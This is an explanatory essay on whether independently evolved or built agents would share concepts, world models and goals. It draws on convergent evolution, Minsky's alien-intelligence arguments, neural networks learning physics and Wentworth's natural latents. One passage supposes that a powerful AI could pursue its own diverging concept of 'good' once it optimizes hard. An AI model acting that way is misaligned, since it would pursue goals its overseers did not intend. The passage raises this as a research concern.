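# Which Parts of an Intelligent Agent's Design Independent Civilizations Would Converge On

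## What it means for minds to converge, and how to test it

An intelligent agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve its goals. Animals, people and some computer programs are agents. If two civilizations that never met each evolved or built such agents, some parts of their designs would probably match and others would not. We have no second civilization to inspect, so the evidence comes from mathematics, from artificial neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections), and from animals whose abilities evolved separately.

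Suppose that people on Earth and the inhabitants of a planet around a distant star each build a machine to run a city's water supply. Neither side has ever received a signal from the other. An engineer who somehow got hold of both machines could compare them part by part:

- Concepts are the categories into which a machine sorts what it meets, such as "pipe", "leak" or "drought".
- A world model is its internal means of predicting what follows from its actions, for instance how far the reservoir will fall if it opens a valve.
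- Learning signals are the quantities it uses to correct itself, such as the gap between the water level it predicted and the level it measured.
- Preference structure, or goal structure, is the way its wants fit together: one consistent ranking of outcomes, or several drives that compete.
- Instrumental subgoals are things it pursues because they help with other goals, such as electricity and spare parts.
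- Final goals are things it wants for their own sake, perhaps clean water in every home.
- Value pointers are the links from its goals to the concepts or real things those goals are about, so that "clean water" means the water and not the reading on a purity sensor.

Final goals and value pointers matter most for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. They can also vary independently of the rest of the design. *Convergence of abstractions*, a description of a research programme, sketches a system whose world model contains an accurate representation of human values, and a simpler mechanism that points to that representation as the thing to optimize. An alien machine that had studied humans might have that representation but optimize something else.

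Other people would divide an agent into different parts, though perhaps not very different ones. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) describes a model of the agent that psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience broadly share. Their agreement is a good reason to use such a list, but because these fields have borrowed from one another for decades, it is only weak evidence that an alien engineer would draw up the same one.

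### Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins

Biologists have long argued about a version of this question. Sharks are fish, dolphins are mammals, and ichthyosaurs were marine reptiles, yet all three evolved similar streamlined bodies from very different ancestors. Biologists call this convergent evolution. A trait is convergent when it arises repeatedly from separate origins because similar pressures favour it, and contingent when it depends on particular starting points, accidents or design choices that could have been different.

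The usual explanation for the resemblance is that all three animals needed to swim fast and use energy efficiently, and water resists every swimmer in the same way. This explanation is less certain than the resemblance itself. Gutarra, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of body plan evolution on the hydrodynamic drag and energy requirements*, simulated water flowing around digital models of nine ichthyosaurs and a bottlenose dolphin. Over roughly 160 million years, ichthyosaurs went from long, snake-like bodies to stocky, fish-like ones, but this change had no major effect on drag, so similar designs may have a cause other than the obvious one.

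The match also has limits. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit points out in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) that the shark's form depends on a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas without one, and their bodies evolved differently. But squid are spindle-shaped too, as the philosophers Powell and Mariscal note in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (2015). Animals with and without backbones both evolved the rough outline, while only vertebrates evolved the more detailed dolphin-like form. Powell and Mariscal discuss a prediction by the biologist George McGhee that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Few people would object if "very similar" means only spindle-shaped, but every case supporting a closer resemblance comes from vertebrates, so the evidence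 doesn't extend to animals without backbones.

A backbone doesn't guarantee the dolphin's shape either. Plesiosaurs were also reptiles that returned to the sea, but *Large size in aquatic tetrapods compensates for high drag* describes them as swimming by underwater flight with four large, rigid flippers, a method unique among four-limbed animals and their descendants.

Some traits recur in animals with very different body plans. Cuttlefish, flatworms, rays and knifefish all swim by sending waves along an elongated fin. *Convergent Evolution of Mechanically Optimal Locomotion in Aquatic Invertebrates and Vertebrates* (Bale, Neveln and colleagues, 2015) reports that the ratio of the waves' length to their average height averaged 19.5 across 22 species, with a standard deviation of 3. This style of swimming arose independently at least eight times, in three of the main divisions of the animal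 kingdom. Using a robotic fin and computer simulations, the team found that thrust peaks at a ratio of about 20 whatever the fin's size or shape, and that a ratio of 10 or 30 reduces it by almost a quarter. They left out one seahorse that did not fit, because its reported fin movements looked physically unrealizable. The ratio that evolved repeatedly is therefore close to the one that selection for thrust would favor. But the convergence is limited to animals that have such a fin. Only about 1,000 of some 33,000 fish species swim this way, and the fastest fish use their bodies and tails.

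### What is the trait contingent on?

Convergence is nested in this way almost everywhere. It is therefore more useful to ask what a trait depends on, and how common that condition is, than to ask whether the trait by itself is convergent or contingent.

The best-known image of contingency comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989), which argues that if the tape of life were replayed from an early point, nothing like humans would evolve again. Gould thought the experiment impossible, but biologists now run small versions of it. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many of them, including one in which 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved from the same ancestor under identical conditions. After more than 65,000 generations, only one population had evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence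 of oxygen. Researchers then restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, taken at 16 points in its history. The ability evolved again only in samples from generation 20,000 or later, because by then some earlier mutation had made it possible.

Experiments of this kind also show plenty of repetition, especially in overall fitness. Blount and colleagues report that, in both the laboratory and the field, close relatives tend to evolve alike, while lineages with long separate histories more often evolve different solutions. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but the woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chiselling teeth and a long finger. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, Losos says it is no use adding to the lists of cases where convergence did and didn't happen, and that the question is why it happens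 sometimes and not others.

Depending on something common hardly limits where a trait can evolve. Life on Earth depends on nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA, but Powell and Mariscal point out that these may form readily in asteroid impacts and so be common in the universe. They reserve the term "radically contingent" for outcomes that depend on events unlikely to recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. The number of times a trait has evolved on Earth can therefore be a misleading guide to whether it would evolve elsewhere. Flowers specialized for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but every case depended on beetles. Vessels that carry water through an organism have evolved far less often, but they are more likely to evolve on another planet because they depend on the physics of water, which is the same everywhere.

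### The test

Three questions apply to every part of an agent. Did the matching features originate independently? Which pressures, and which aspects of their environment and starting design, did the two lineages share? Does the similarity persist when those change?

Eyes illustrate these questions. Camera-type eyes, with a lens and a retina, have arisen in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods and jellyfish-like animals, and even in single-celled organisms. Light and the laws of optics are the same for all of them, and would be the same on other worlds. But these eyes may not be fully independent, because groups as distant as vertebrates and arthropods inherited Pax-6, a gene that sets off eye development, from a common ancestor. Powell and Mariscal argue that the eyes still count as convergent, because gene-manipulation studies show that Pax-6 does not produce the specific structures that match.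 The light-sensing cell is a harder problem because it may have arisen only once, although a trait with a single origin can still be the only one that works. They conclude that complex eyes are a robust outcome once light-sensing cells exist, but that it remains open whether the cells themselves are.

Common ancestry is the usual reason that seemingly independent cases of convergence aren't independent, and it can be hard to detect. *Anolis* lizards on separate Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same set of body types, and several biologists took this as evidence against Gould's claim that evolution would turn out differently if replayed. Powell and Mariscal reject it as a test of that claim because the lizards all began with nearly the same developmental machinery, which may have steered them to the same results. Evolutionary distance is only a rough guide to independence, since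 even animals as distantly related as flies and mice inherited versions of the same gene, Pax-6, that help control eye development.

For AI systems, shared training data is like shared ancestry. Two networks that learned from the same human writing both inherit from the people who wrote it, even if the companies that built them worked separately. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the limits of universality, argues that current systems converge toward the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". The later sections on trained networks discuss how much of the measured agreement this explains. Copied designs have a similar effect. When two laboratories build on the same published architecture and train for the same objective, a match between their systems may reflect those shared choices.

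Two designs can also appear to match when they do not, because the measurement is flawed. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a brain or network encodes an input. To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same inputs and compute a similarity score from the two sets of patterns. Unrelated networks should score zero, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that on common measures they do not. For one widely used family of scores, the score expected by chance grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of values in each pattern and *n* is the number of inputs. Wider networks therefore look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high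 score by chance.

Scores that count shared neighbours are less affected. If each of *n* inputs has *k* nearest neighbours in each network, chance alone gives an overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 1 percent for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any score. They shuffle one network's patterns so that the patterns no longer match their inputs, recompute the score many times, and count only the similarity beyond what the shuffled versions typically reach. When the reported figure is a best match over layers, they also take the best match in each shuffled version.

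Biology has a looser form of the same problem. *What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015) finds that researchers define and measure convergence inconsistently, which compromises the conclusions they draw from it. Counting is also a problem. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, but as Blount and colleagues observe, nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving them.

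Errors can also hide convergence. The biologist Geerat Vermeij found that seemingly unique adaptations become more common the further back one looks. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, he thought this was because it is hard to tell unique from repeated evolution over such long spans, since gaps in the fossil record can make an adaptation that evolved several times look as if it evolved once. Any claim that a trait such as the backbone "evolved only once" hundreds of millions of years ago therefore deserves some caution.

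### Natural abstractions and convergent abstractions

In this debate, an abstraction is a concept that summarizes many details in a few. The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed that some abstractions are natural. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticizes the idea, describes these as low-dimensional summaries of the information relevant for prediction, on which a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge. Temperature is the standard example. A gas contains an enormous number of moving molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature capture most of what matters about it from a distance.

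Kulveit thinks this combines two claims that should be separated, that the world itself supports certain compact summaries and that different learners end up with the same ones. Learners might agree because they have similar data, tasks and machinery and few workable solutions to choose from, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar body shapes. That agreement could vanish if any of those conditions changed. Kulveit calls concepts that learners share for these reasons convergent abstractions. Agreement between similar systems is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot by itself show that a concept is part of the world's structure.

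The proposal makes graded predictions about which concepts aliens would have. Computation uses resources in this universe, so any mind benefits from compressing what it knows. Describing an apple atom by atom would take roughly 10^25 numbers, but a few are often enough if the apple is treated as one object with a position and a momentum. Kulveit therefore expects aliens to have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects and causal structure. Aliens who live at about the human scale and act in similar environments should also have categories resembling liquids, containers, tools and perhaps markets. Aliens would acquire the concepts of apples, money and promises only by studying Earth or human data.

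Kulveit's main example of hidden contingency is image classifiers. They usually label ordinary photographs of apples as people would, but may confidently label one a toaster after someone adds a faint pattern that a person sees as noise. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could also recognize, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. Kulveit takes this to mean that systems trained on internet photographs converge on a human-like concept of an elephant, but that this convergence depends on a design that handles different scales consistently.

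The first commenter under the post doubted that Kulveit had shown a clear difference between the two hypotheses. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and space efficiently, are close to universal, so agents with different senses should still share many concepts. Kulveit's point about the resources computation takes supports much of this. The two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions about concepts that follow from prediction and efficiency alone. They differ where agreement also requires something like a human scale, a particular architecture or a social life. The commenter accepted that adding such requirements would give up the strength that makes the natural version interesting.

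Commenters also debated whether there is one right way to group things in the world. One objected that colours that are close together when described by red, green and blue content can be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness, so two learners might share a grouping only because they share a description. The other side replied that information theory does not depend on this choice. If points are drawn from two sources and the picture is warped smoothly until no clusters are visible, the shortest description of the data still involves two sources. The objector was not persuaded that this had been established for concepts in general.

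Kulveit thinks the question matters in practice because of the concept of good. Some people take models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 as a sign that training can find a general, possibly natural, concept of goodness. If so, training a capable learner on human data might solve part of alignment. But if minds converge on the concept only under narrow conditions, the human and AI versions could agree in nearly every ordinary case and diverge once a powerful system optimizes hard for its own version. Kulveit does not know which is true. The commenter who defended natural abstractions guessed that "good", as humans know it, is not one of them.

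## Why any problem-solver might arrive at the same basic ideas

Kulveit expects aliens to share our arithmetic because every mind has to economize on computation. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made a similar argument four decades earlier in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). Any problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Minsky thought these limits would lead aliens to think in ways we could follow well enough for the two sides to converse if both wanted to.

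### Objects, causes and goals

Minsky's economics principle is that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, because it needs them to manage scarce resources. The idea of an object helps a mind manage space and the materials that fill it. The idea of a goal helps it decide how to use its time, including the time it spends thinking.

Minsky argues that aliens would need to divide scenes into objects to make use of what they remember. A scene with 50 features has 2^50 possible subsets of features, about a quadrillion. A creature that stored only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it couldn't apply what it had learned to anything new. If it groups features into objects that it can recognize again, it can reuse what it knows about each object. Looking for causes helps in a similar way. When a great many small effects add up to a change, no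 animal can keep track of all the combinations, so it does better to look for the few features that predict which actions will work.

This is a good reason to expect any problem-solver to divide the world into reusable parts, though not necessarily as we do. Minsky went further and suggested that nouns, verbs and embedded clauses reflect mental machinery that any general intelligence would need. The evidence for that comes from human languages, and so from only one species.

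### A search through the simplest machines

According to Minsky's sparseness principle, every evolving intelligence will eventually come across certain ideas, such as arithmetic, because nothing else that does the same job is nearly as simple. Minsky based the principle partly on an experiment with Turing machines, the idealized computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write in the cell, which way to move and which state to enter next.

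Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, set out to list every possible machine, starting with the smallest, and see what each one did. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *History [of Turing machines]*, dates this work to around 1961 and says it covered all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols. Each machine needs a rule for each of the four combinations of state and symbol, and there are eight possible rules for each combination (two symbols to write, two directions and two next states), which gives 8^4 = 4,096 machines.

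Some of the machines stopped. Many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. According to Minsky, the few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols longer, one symbol at a time, without end. Minsky called these A-machines because they do a fragment of arithmetic, and he concluded that a growing mind would be bound to find some of them. He thought B-machines, which count in a similar but different way, would be so much more complicated that no brain was likely to find one before it had found many A-machines.

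The general claim is that two simple processes that produce similar results will usually produce identical ones. There are far fewer short sets of rules than patterns of behaviour, so no short set of rules produces most patterns. A small change to a simple pattern will therefore usually result in one that no simple process generates.

The experiment was small, however. In *Turing machine enumeration*, Wolfram finds that only 560 of the 4,096 machines are distinct once obvious equivalences are removed, and only 25 remain after several kinds of trivial machine are excluded. Wolfram also describes what Minsky's group found as "repetitive and nested behavior", so whether all the interesting machines did the same thing may depend on who describes them.

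### Arithmetic without the number 4

Minsky asks readers to invent a number system like the ordinary one but without 4. Counting goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7. Adding 2 to 2 means taking two steps up from 2, first to 3 and then to 5, so 2 + 2 = 5. Likewise, 3 + 3 = 7 and 5 + 5 = 9, which makes 5, 7 and 9 even numbers. Every result matches ordinary arithmetic if we read 5 as "four", 6 as "five" and so on, because the numbers have the same properties under new names.

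If 5 keeps its old properties, 3 + 2 is still 5. But 3 + 1 is now 5 as well, because 5 comes straight after 3. Then 1 equals 2, so the system is no use for counting.

Treating two different numbers as equal also has drastic effects. If 139 equals 145, then their difference, 6, must be zero, and 4 + 5 is 3. This is how a clock with six hours would work, and it is no more complicated than ordinary arithmetic. Minsky dismissed such systems as useless for keeping track of real things, but they show that his thesis, that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated", is too strong. The thesis is more plausible for systems that can count collections of any size, and Minsky accepted that whether two ideas are similar depends on what we want to use them for.

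Another possible counterexample comes from logic. Wolfram (2021), in *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?*, points out that infinitely many systems besides the ordinary whole numbers satisfy the Peano axioms, the standard rules of arithmetic. These systems contain extra numbers, but they barely weaken the thesis because they are complicated. The logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no computer program can carry out addition in any of them.

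### Seven ingredients of intelligence

Minsky listed seven ingredients that seemed essential for solving hard new problems quickly, and expected intelligent aliens to have them all. His argument supports some much better than others.

| Ingredient | Purpose | Support from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | Breaking hard problems into simpler ones | Suggested. No equally powerful method was in sight in 1985, but that is not a proof. |
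| Sub-objects | Describing things by their parts and relations | Supported by the need to reuse what one has learned. |
| Cause-symbols | Explaining how things change | Partly supported. Prediction requires picking out a few important features, but perhaps not explicit symbols for causes. |
| Memories | Building up experience of similar problems | Supported for any mind that learns. |
| Economics | Allocating scarce resources | Supported directly by the limits on space, time and materials. |
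| Planning | Organizing work before filling in details | Suggested. Predicting the results of several actions in a row is useful, but there may be other ways to organize work. |
| Self-awareness | Looking after the problem-solver's own welfare | Suggested. The habit of seeking causes may lead people to name a cause of their own actions, "I". |

The Turing machine experiment supports none of the seven, since it found only counting. Minsky suspected that some ideas about objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way, but he had no comparable search to support this.

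Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". They may apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control over the physical world. He also expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, because they can have many variations, and warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy only because complex machinery in the brain handles it.

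### Simple in which language?

How simple a process is depends on the language we write it in. A standard theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, the shortest program for a task in A is at most *c* symbols longer than the shortest in B, because we can always write an interpreter for B in A. The number *c* is the length of that interpreter, so it is the same for every task. It hardly matters for long programs, but the sparseness argument is about the very shortest programs, and an interpreter can be many times longer than those.

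What a search finds depends on the conventions used. In *[One-sided] Turing machines*, Wolfram examines another set of 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols. Their tapes extend only to the left, and each machine takes a binary number as input and may output another. Together they compute 351 different functions, most of which rearrange digits in ways that have no traditional mathematical meaning. Seventeen of the machines add one to their input, and none add two. Among nearly three million machines with three states, 8,934 add one, by 25 different methods, and only 14 add two.

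So a machine that adds one is far easier to find than a machine that adds two, as Minsky would expect. But Wolfram also reports that it is quite common for two machines to compute almost the same function, which should be rare if the sparseness principle is right. And under these conventions, no machine of any size can directly double a number, even though a person can double a binary number by writing a zero at the end.

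A much larger search has since found stranger ways to count. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) worked out whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines ever halts, and checked the whole proof by computer. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them counts in a notation based on the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) instead of powers of ten. Another uses a disguised Gray code, which orders binary numbers so that only one digit changes at each step. These two look like Minsky's B-machines because they count the ordinary whole numbers in unfamiliar notations. Problem-solvers therefore seem more likely to converge on counting than on any particular way of writing numbers.

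### Would alien science look like ours?

Aliens who share our arithmetic might still have a very different science. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, describes science as an interaction between nature and the beings who investigate it. Aliens would investigate the same nature with different bodies and in different societies, so they might ask other questions and use concepts we could not grasp. Rescher also doesn't think intelligent beings are certain to develop science.

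In *Beyond Experience* (2001), another philosopher, Norman Swartz, gives examples from physics. Textbooks usually treat mass, length and time as the basic quantities of Newton's mechanics. But we can also define a body's mass by how strongly it attracts other bodies at a given distance, which makes mass a combination of length and time (length cubed divided by time squared). In the 1920s physicists developed two versions of quantum mechanics, one based on waves and the other on matrices, which are grids of numbers. Swartz imagines one civilization that has only the wave version and another that has only the matrix version, and neither can recognize the other's messages as mathematics.

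That is a problem for communication, but less of one for convergence. Erwin Schrödinger soon showed that the two versions are equivalent, so the two civilizations would have found the same theory without knowing it. Swartz also argues that Newton's physics was no more inevitable than Beethoven's music. The comparison seems weak because a theory of motion, unlike a sonata, has to predict where the planets will be.

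Wolfram questions whether every intelligence would need even arithmetic. Numbers are useful only to a mind that sorts the world into distinct things of the same kind. Someone who knows each of their dogs by name and character may never think to count them. Likewise, an advanced AI might run a city's transport without a timetable by computing a separate route for every vehicle, and Wolfram sees no reason why it would need numbers internally. But it would still have to avoid sending five passengers to a car with four seats. Wolfram also concedes that aliens who arrive in a starship must already see the universe somewhat as we do, which may make numbers inevitable for them.

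Aliens who count may not care about the same parts of mathematics as we do. Any system with counting and multiplication has prime numbers, but in *A New Kind of Science* Wolfram doubts that every advanced intelligence would consider them significant.

In a later essay, *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram proposes a Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which almost any process that is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as a brain's. Wolfram is willing to call even the weather an alien intelligence on this basis, while granting that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to it. Minsky had already considered whether storms and streams might be intelligent, and replied that it makes no sense to use the word if nobody can say how they resemble us. Storms have no goals, so they are not agents in the sense used here. But if Wolfram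 is right, computing power alone does not lead to concepts like ours. The pressure Minsky describes acts only on something that has problems to solve and limited means of solving them.

### Do two AI scientists agree?

Neural networks offer a way to test part of this. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to predict accelerations in simple physical systems from positions and velocities, then examined what theory each had learned. For each system, each network learned a formula that assigns a single number to every state of motion. A final layer, shared by all the systems, combined 172 expressions built from that formula to make the prediction.

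Physicists have two standard theories that work in roughly this way. The Hamiltonian approach usually starts from kinetic energy plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian from kinetic energy minus potential energy. The networks could learn either, or something else.

Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of four systems, including a spring and a pendulum. The networks had the same design but started from different random settings. Their individual weights differed a great deal, but the main pattern of activity in the final layer was strongly correlated across most of them. Fu and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the same underlying theory. However, they also found that this pattern mostly corresponds to the true acceleration, which every network was trained to predict, so much of the agreement may show only that the networks got the right answer.

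In a second, more informative experiment, Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on a growing set of systems, adding gravity, a spring that obeys special relativity and two invented systems. When trained on only the spring and the pendulum, more than 90 percent of the networks learned a Hamiltonian-like formula. As harder systems were added, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian and relied on fewer expressions. In a separate test on a double pendulum, the Lagrangian matched what the successful networks had learned more closely than the Hamiltonian did, with an R² of 0.97 compared with 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match.

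More varied evidence left fewer workable theories, which is a different route to convergence from Minsky's search through simple processes. But the choice of language mattered here too, because the Lagrangian works directly with positions and velocities, while the Hamiltonian needs a particular kind of momentum that the data did not always supply. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this makes the shift less surprising, and they don't know whether it would persist if networks learned their own coordinates.

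The networks were also far from independent. They shared their data, their design and a list of expressions that already included the Lagrangian's, so they are more like the 12 bacterial populations that started from one ancestor than like two civilizations. In preliminary trials, larger networks agreed more. Networks with other designs were much harder to train, and it is still unknown whether they would arrive at the same theory.

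## When two agents must share concepts

The networks that learned a Hamiltonian and those that learned a Lagrangian predicted the same motions. Physicists also got the same predictions from quantum mechanics whether they built it on waves or matrices. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued more generally that two models can make the same testable predictions with radically different internal parts. An alien machine could then make all the same forecasts as ours without having any of our concepts, and we couldn't detect the difference by testing its forecasts.

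In practice, people seem to share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. A few dogs are far too few to single out "dog" from all the ways a baby could group what it sees, so the baby must have ruled out most of those groupings before hearing the word. But babies have similar brains as well as a common world, so Kulveit's caution about agreement between similar learners applies to them.

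### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's answer to Quine is that the world largely determines which concepts capable learners form. His *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes everyday abstraction as summarizing whatever information about one chunk of the world is relevant "far away". A driver on the other side of town needs to know that a bridge is closed, but not where each barrier stands. We can usually choose the chunks so that the summaries are short, and Wentworth thinks science could not work as it does if this were rare. He hypothesizes that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones.

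In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth explains why temperature is a summary of this kind. Molecules in a box collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Nobody can measure a real gas perfectly, so even a superintelligence starts out slightly uncertain. Its uncertainty grows exponentially until what it knew about individual molecules is useless. Only quantities that stay constant survive, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. After a short time, the best possible forecast depends on those three numbers alone. (For a given number of molecules, the temperature of a simple gas is equivalent to its energy.)

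Wentworth calls this argument "territory-first" because nearly all of it is about the gas. Its only assumption about the observer is that measurements are imperfect, which is as true of an alien as of us. But few concepts have such a clean physical argument behind them. Natural latents are an attempt to define what makes temperature shareable, so that we can look for the same property in other concepts.

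### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment. Both models assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. Each model also contains latent variables, which Alice or Bob infers rather than observes directly, and Alice's may look nothing like Bob's.

The theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable A, written H(A), is the average number of bits needed to specify its value, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once we know B. If H(A | B) is zero, B determines A.

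A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). If we roll a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help us predict the later ones. Once we know the bias, they tell us nothing more.
- **Redundancy.** We can recover Λ from either observable alone, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero or, in the approximate version, at most some small number ε. The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense if any small patch of a photograph of its frame reveals it.

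Either condition is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying both is hard. A latent that includes far too much, such as a complete copy of X₁, always mediates, and one that includes nothing is always redundant. Temperature comes close to satisfying both in a gas at equilibrium, because it is nearly the same in any fairly large region, and the details of well-separated regions are otherwise almost unrelated.

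### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's central result is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent. We can compute Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Fixing the value of Λ makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so the two answers must be independent too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they never vary, so Λ′ has just one possible value once we know Λ.

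If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result, and the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

Now suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Bob's latents have to explain the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so together they are a mediator, and Alice's latent can be computed from them, however strange Bob's concepts are. If Bob's latent is natural too, the same argument works in the other direction, and the two latents are the same variable up to relabeling.

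Natural latents are also the only ones with this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ as his latent. It counts as a mediator because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₂ alone as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

This lazy version of Bob also shows how weak the guarantee is. A Bob who records the position and velocity of every molecule has the concept of temperature only in the sense that somebody could calculate the temperature from his records, and Bob may never do so. Quine worried that two successful models might have nothing in common inside. The theorem rules this out wherever a natural latent exists, but it doesn't guarantee that both minds will think in terms of that latent.

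Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons why many minds would track natural latents. First, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least as much information. A system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel should therefore tend to compute it along the way. Like Minsky's argument, this reason applies only to minds with limited resources. Second, a natural latent is the largest redundant variable, so a system that must keep working when any one input is unreliable should tend to track it. Wentworth and Lorell offer both reasons as intuitions, without proof.

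### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, because the flips are independent once we know it. The majority result is almost redundant, because both batches will usually have the same one unless the coin is nearly fair. We can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from a thousand flips, so the second batch leaves the first batch's majority in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is roughly 6 percent, and the doubt is then about one bit, which suggests an average of 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

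By the theorem, the bias should determine the majority result to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own majority with no error.

Neither variable is fully natural. A batch doesn't reveal the exact bias, and the majority result doesn't explain everything the batches have in common, since "mostly heads" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but leaves more of the dependence unexplained. The theorem's tolerance for errors matters because most interesting cases involve compromises like this one.

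How we group the observations also matters. One roll of a die gives very little evidence about its bias, but 500 rolls give a lot, so the bias comes much closer to being natural between two halves of a long series than between single rolls. A reviewer of an earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, gives an everyday example. Social scientists describe average differences between men and women, but nobody could discover one by meeting one man and one woman. Someone who meets only a few people might reasonably never form the concept, while someone with census data would.

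### When there is nothing to share

Wentworth and Lorell prove that an exact natural latent exists only in an unusual kind of world. Because we can compute the latent from either observable, some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂. Apart from this constraint, X₁ and X₂ must be independent.

If one component of a physical system almost never changes over a period while everything else gets thoroughly scrambled, that component is approximately natural between the start and end of the period. The energy of a gas in a sealed, insulated box is an example. Systems that mix at every speed don't divide into slow and fast parts this way, and a useful summary of them may not exist.

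Science textbooks may give the wrong impression of how often a system can be summarized simply. A commenter under *The Plan* observes that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C. Physicists can measure the number or reproduce it in a detailed simulation, but a diagram of the causes would have countless arrows. People draw diagrams only for the cases that human minds can handle. Another commenter thought that heuristics could explain the figure to within ten degrees or so, which suggests that how well a system can be summarized depends on the precision needed.

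### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but minds have many concepts, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using an imaginary information desk. The clerks look up answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched.

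Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains them, the clerk must fetch the explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, is better. Ordinary data compression aims instead to make the whole library as short as possible, but a clerk would typically have to unpack everything to answer one question.

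In the mathematical version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. Each latent has a label listing the observables it contributes to, and the latents that contribute to an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The score of a subset of observables is the total entropy of all the latents that contribute to any of its members, counting only the information in each latent that broader latents (those whose labels include all the same observables and more) do not already supply. This score is never lower than the entropy of the subset. If the two are equal for every subset, the condensation is perfect.

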